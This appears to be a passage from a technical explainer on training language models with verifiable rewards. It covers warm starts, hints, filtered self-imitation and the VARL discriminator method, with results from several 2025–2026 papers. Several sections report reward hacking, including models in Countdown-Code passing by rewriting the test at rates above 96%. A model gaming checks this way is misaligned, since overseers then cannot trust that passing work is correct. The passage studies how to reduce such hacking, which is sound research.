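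On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model, 19.3% for the trained model and 18.4% for the mixture. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. However, when Zhang and colleagues used the base model's preferred token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 was only 14.7%. The training had changed few decisions, but the base model could not make those decisions correctly by itself.

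### Warm starts

A developer can fine-tune a model on a few examples until it produces its first successes, then train it with the check. The short SFT stage is called a *warm start*. If it raises the model's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, the share of eight-attempt groups with at least one success rises from under 1% to 34%. *FormaRL* used 1,000 pairs to warm-start a model that had almost never produced a usable translation.

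Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, choose the examples according to what the model can already do. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample up to 256 solutions to each problem and record when the first correct one appears.
2. Select 10 problems that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 samples, and 10 that it just fails to solve within 256.
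3. Have a stronger model write solutions to these 20 problems, and train on them with SFT.
4. Run GRPO on a wider range of problems, including enough that the model can sometimes solve.

After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the starting level across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Very few examples can therefore accompany a gain in coverage, although the choice of problems also differed in this comparison. Cai and colleagues also asked the stronger model to try several approaches and check its work, so the examples may have taught a general way of working more than the solutions to particular problems.

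In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide for developers with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends a similar order, with SFT first and then partial credit if the reward stays at zero.

Too much SFT can make the later stage less useful. If a model has memorised the training answers and succeeds 99% of the time, all eight answers in a group receive the same reward with probability 0.92. The probability is the same for a model that fails 99% of the time. Using different problems for the two stages avoids this.

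*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a related effect when comparing two kinds of SFT before reinforcement learning. After SFT on the component skills of a task, reinforcement learning produced solutions that the SFT model did not find even with hundreds of attempts. After SFT on the complete task, the SFT model matched the reinforcement-learned model with about 32 attempts. This suggests using SFT to teach the component skills and reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine them. It doesn't show that SFT on the complete task gives a worse final model, since it may have left less for reinforcement learning to discover.

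The content of the examples can also do harm. In *Countdown-Code*, later reinforcement learning amplified hacks that appeared in only about 1% of the demonstrations. Examples that contain only finished answers can teach a model to answer without reasoning first, and a warm start on them would then remove an ability that reinforcement learning needs.

### Showing part of the answer

Examples can also make a problem easier during sampling. Suppose a model has to prove the earlier theorem about even integers, and a reference proof exists:

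```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The two `obtain` lines express $a$ as $m + m$ and $b$ as $n + n$. The last line gives $m + n$ as the number whose double is $a + b$ and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic tactic. If the prompt includes the two `obtain` lines, the model only has to write the last line. Lean then checks the whole proof.

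*Max Out GRPO Signal* controls difficulty by adjusting the length of such a prefix to reach a target success rate, and uses no prefix on problems that are already easy enough. A pass-or-fail reward varies most when half the attempts pass, so target rates near 50% are attractive. Training raises the probability of successful continuations but not of the prefix itself, and the model gets no prefix at test time.

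*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates when such help is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the success rate without help and $s$ the rate with it. After $K$ ordinary attempts and $K_g$ guided ones, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^K (1-s)^{K_g}$$

Guided attempts are better than the same number of additional ordinary ones whenever $s > p$. With $p = 1\%$ and $s = 20\%$, eight ordinary and eight guided attempts together have an 85% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for 16 ordinary attempts.

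Success with a hint is useful only if the model later succeeds without one. Training with a hint $h$ improves $p_\theta(y \mid x, h)$, and any improvement in $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ comes from the shared weights. A hint that gives away the difficult step could produce rewards but teach the model very little.

Ouyang and colleagues' results fit this concern. When the reward came from tests, revealing a random quarter of the reference program helped DiffuCoder, but revealing three quarters gave a HumanEval score of 53.3, about the same as with no hint. With a static-analysis reward, revealing three quarters at random lowered the score from 67.1 to 32.1. Filling small gaps in an almost complete program is poor practice for writing one from the beginning. Revealing the same proportion in whole syntactic units lowered the score only to 64.8.

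Several methods therefore give the model help only on prompts where every ordinary attempt fails. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints to these prompts and removes them once some attempts succeed. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to write the hints from the question, a failed attempt and the reference. It scores each hint partly on whether success with the hint is likely to carry over to the prompt without it. *Selective Off-Policy Reference Tuning with Plan Guidance* (2026) trains the model to imitate the reference directly on these prompts, but gives more weight to tokens that follow from a plan extracted from the reference. This weighting could reduce how much training goes toward matching arbitrary wording.

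### Imitating the model's own accepted outputs

A developer without references can still use the SFT loss. The model writes $n$ outputs, the checker discards the failures, and SFT trains on the rest. Averaged over all $n$ outputs, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

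The two sides are equal because a discarded output has a reward of 0 and a kept one has a reward of 1. The right-hand side is the policy-gradient estimate with no baseline. One SFT step on fresh, filtered outputs is therefore exactly one step of reinforcement learning.

The earlier example with four outputs confirms this. Output A had a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each, and only D was invalid. An SFT step on A changes A's logit by $+0.5$, and a step on B or C changes A's logit by $-0.5$. Weighting these changes by how often the model writes each output gives $0.25 - 0.15 - 0.05 = 0.05$, the same change as the expected-reward step makes.

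The objections about arbitrary choices and distribution mismatch apply to imitating other people's outputs, not to the SFT loss itself. The loss has neither problem when the outputs come from the current model and have passed a sound check.

The equality holds for only one step. After an update, the kept outputs come from an older version of the model, and further training on them is ordinary SFT on a fixed dataset. In the example, training to convergence on such a dataset would eliminate D and leave A, B and C in the same proportions as before. Sampling again after each step can produce outputs that became likely only during training, but it can also concentrate probability on the most common outputs.

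Without a baseline, individual training steps are noisier, and rejected outputs lose probability only when accepted ones gain it. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared GRPO with RAFT, which trains only on the model's accepted outputs. They conclude that learning from failures improves results at every model size and helps stabilize training for larger models.

They also trained models on a fixed dataset of good and bad outputs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This worked poorly for the smallest model, which rarely succeeded at the start. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, DPO came closer to GRPO and sometimes matched or beat it on unfamiliar tests, at a much lower cost. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter most when a model's behaviour still has to change a lot.

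### Rewarding outputs that pass and look human

Warm starts and hints use examples to help a model pass the check. But a check may accept outputs that people don't want, and examples can then supply a standard that the check lacks. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses examples this way in Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL).

VARL trains two networks together. One writes outputs. The other, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a given output came from the demonstrations and not from the first network. Training repeats these steps:

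1. The model writes several outputs for a prompt, and the checker tests each one.
2. A simple function $\phi$ selects the part that the discriminator should see, such as the final code without the reasoning.
3. The discriminator gives each selected part a probability $D$ between 0 and 1.
4. The model's reward is the verdict multiplied by this probability, and GRPO updates the model.
5. The discriminator trains on demonstrations and on the model's latest accepted outputs.

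The reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y)\, D(\phi(y), x)$$

Suppose that 80% of human bug fixes are small edits and 20% are complete rewrites, while the model's accepted fixes are 20% small edits and 80% rewrites. For each kind of fix, an ideal discriminator outputs the human share divided by the sum of the human and model shares, which is 0.8 for a small edit and 0.2 for a rewrite. A small edit that passes the tests then gets four times the reward of a rewrite that passes, and a fix that fails gets none. As the model's proportions approach the human ones, both outputs approach 0.5, and the reward stops favoring small edits.

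With this method, any small edit that passes can earn a high reward, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce a particular fix. The method therefore avoids much of the problem that arises when a task has many valid answers.

Damani and colleagues argue that multiplying the two scores makes correctness the priority. This is true of each output, but the model can still get a higher average reward by passing the check less often. If rewrites pass 90% of the time and small edits 60%, their average rewards in the example are 0.18 and 0.48, so training favours small edits.

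### What VARL changed

In the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections. They skipped the warm start because the corrections contained no reasoning. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole functions against the prompt's instructions. SFT and training on the discriminator's score alone both produced small edits but improved accuracy little. Evidently, the model learned how small a good fix should be more easily from the demonstrations than how to make a fix correct.

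A second experiment used *Countdown-Code*, the number puzzle in which a model can pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% of them were hacks. Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on them with SFT, then compared VARL with ordinary RLVR at three strengths of the KL penalty. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at every strength with RLVR but was 1% with VARL. VARL also raised the share of puzzles the model really solved from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with an exact check.

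The KL penalty did so little because it was small compared with the reward for hacking. If the SFT model hacks 10% of the time, a model that always hacks, with the same distribution of hacks, has a KL divergence from it of only $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. With the strongest penalty coefficient, 0.01, constant hacking would lower the reward by only 0.023, while each successful hack adds 1. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would also limit legitimate improvement.

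The discriminator gives hacks a lower score as they become more common in the model's outputs. If 90% of a model's accepted outputs are hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator gives a hack 0.1 and an honest solution 0.9. During VARL's training, hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Adding the discriminator's score to the check's score instead of multiplying them worked much worse on this task, because a hack still earned the full reward for passing the check even when the discriminator gave it a low score.

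This reasoning doesn't fully explain the final rate of 1%. Once hacks are rarer among the model's outputs than among the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator should score them above 0.5 and encourage them. The real discriminator did better than the theory predicts, but it may not on other tasks.

Damani and colleagues also applied VARL to stories, with a language-model judge in place of the checker. The trained model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A discriminator given the full stories relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone worked better. The developer's choice of input for the discriminator therefore partly determines what the model learns to imitate.

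VARL can also be unstable because it trains two networks against each other, a problem Damani and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate. The method needs a moderate number of demonstrations as well as a check. The experiments used thousands of demonstrations and three models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The discriminator measures only resemblance to the demonstrations, so a wrong output that resembles them and passes the check can still earn a high reward. For example, the discriminator would easily recognise a blank web page but might miss a subtly mistranslated theorem.

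### When to use examples, a check or both

A developer can begin by sampling from the model and measuring how often it solves each problem. If all 64 attempts at a problem fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. But if most problems produce no successes, a warm start or hints will probably be more efficient than more sampling. Warm-start examples should show the model working as it will in use, including any reasoning and repairs.

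A check is enough when the model already succeeds occasionally, any valid output is acceptable, and the checker has no gap that lets one kind of wrong output pass on many prompts. Proving a theorem whose formal statement is known to be right nearly meets these conditions. If successes are already common, training the model to imitate a filtered set of its own outputs may give most of the benefit without constant sampling.

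Examples are the better choice when no reliable check exists, or when they contain facts that the model is unlikely to produce by chance. A stronger model, if available, can also guide the learner on the learner's own outputs. Verma cites a Qwen team report that this method, called on-policy distillation, reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed.

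Using both the check and the examples throughout training makes sense when the check covers only part of what users want and the examples show the rest, as with small bug fixes. The examples also need inspection, because a discriminator trained mostly on hacks would reward hacks.

The choice of training method also depends on how many attempts the model gets in use. A programming assistant that gives one answer benefits most from a high pass@1, which favours training on the check. A theorem prover that can run thousands of attempts through Lean needs only one success, so its developer should compare training methods at that number of attempts.
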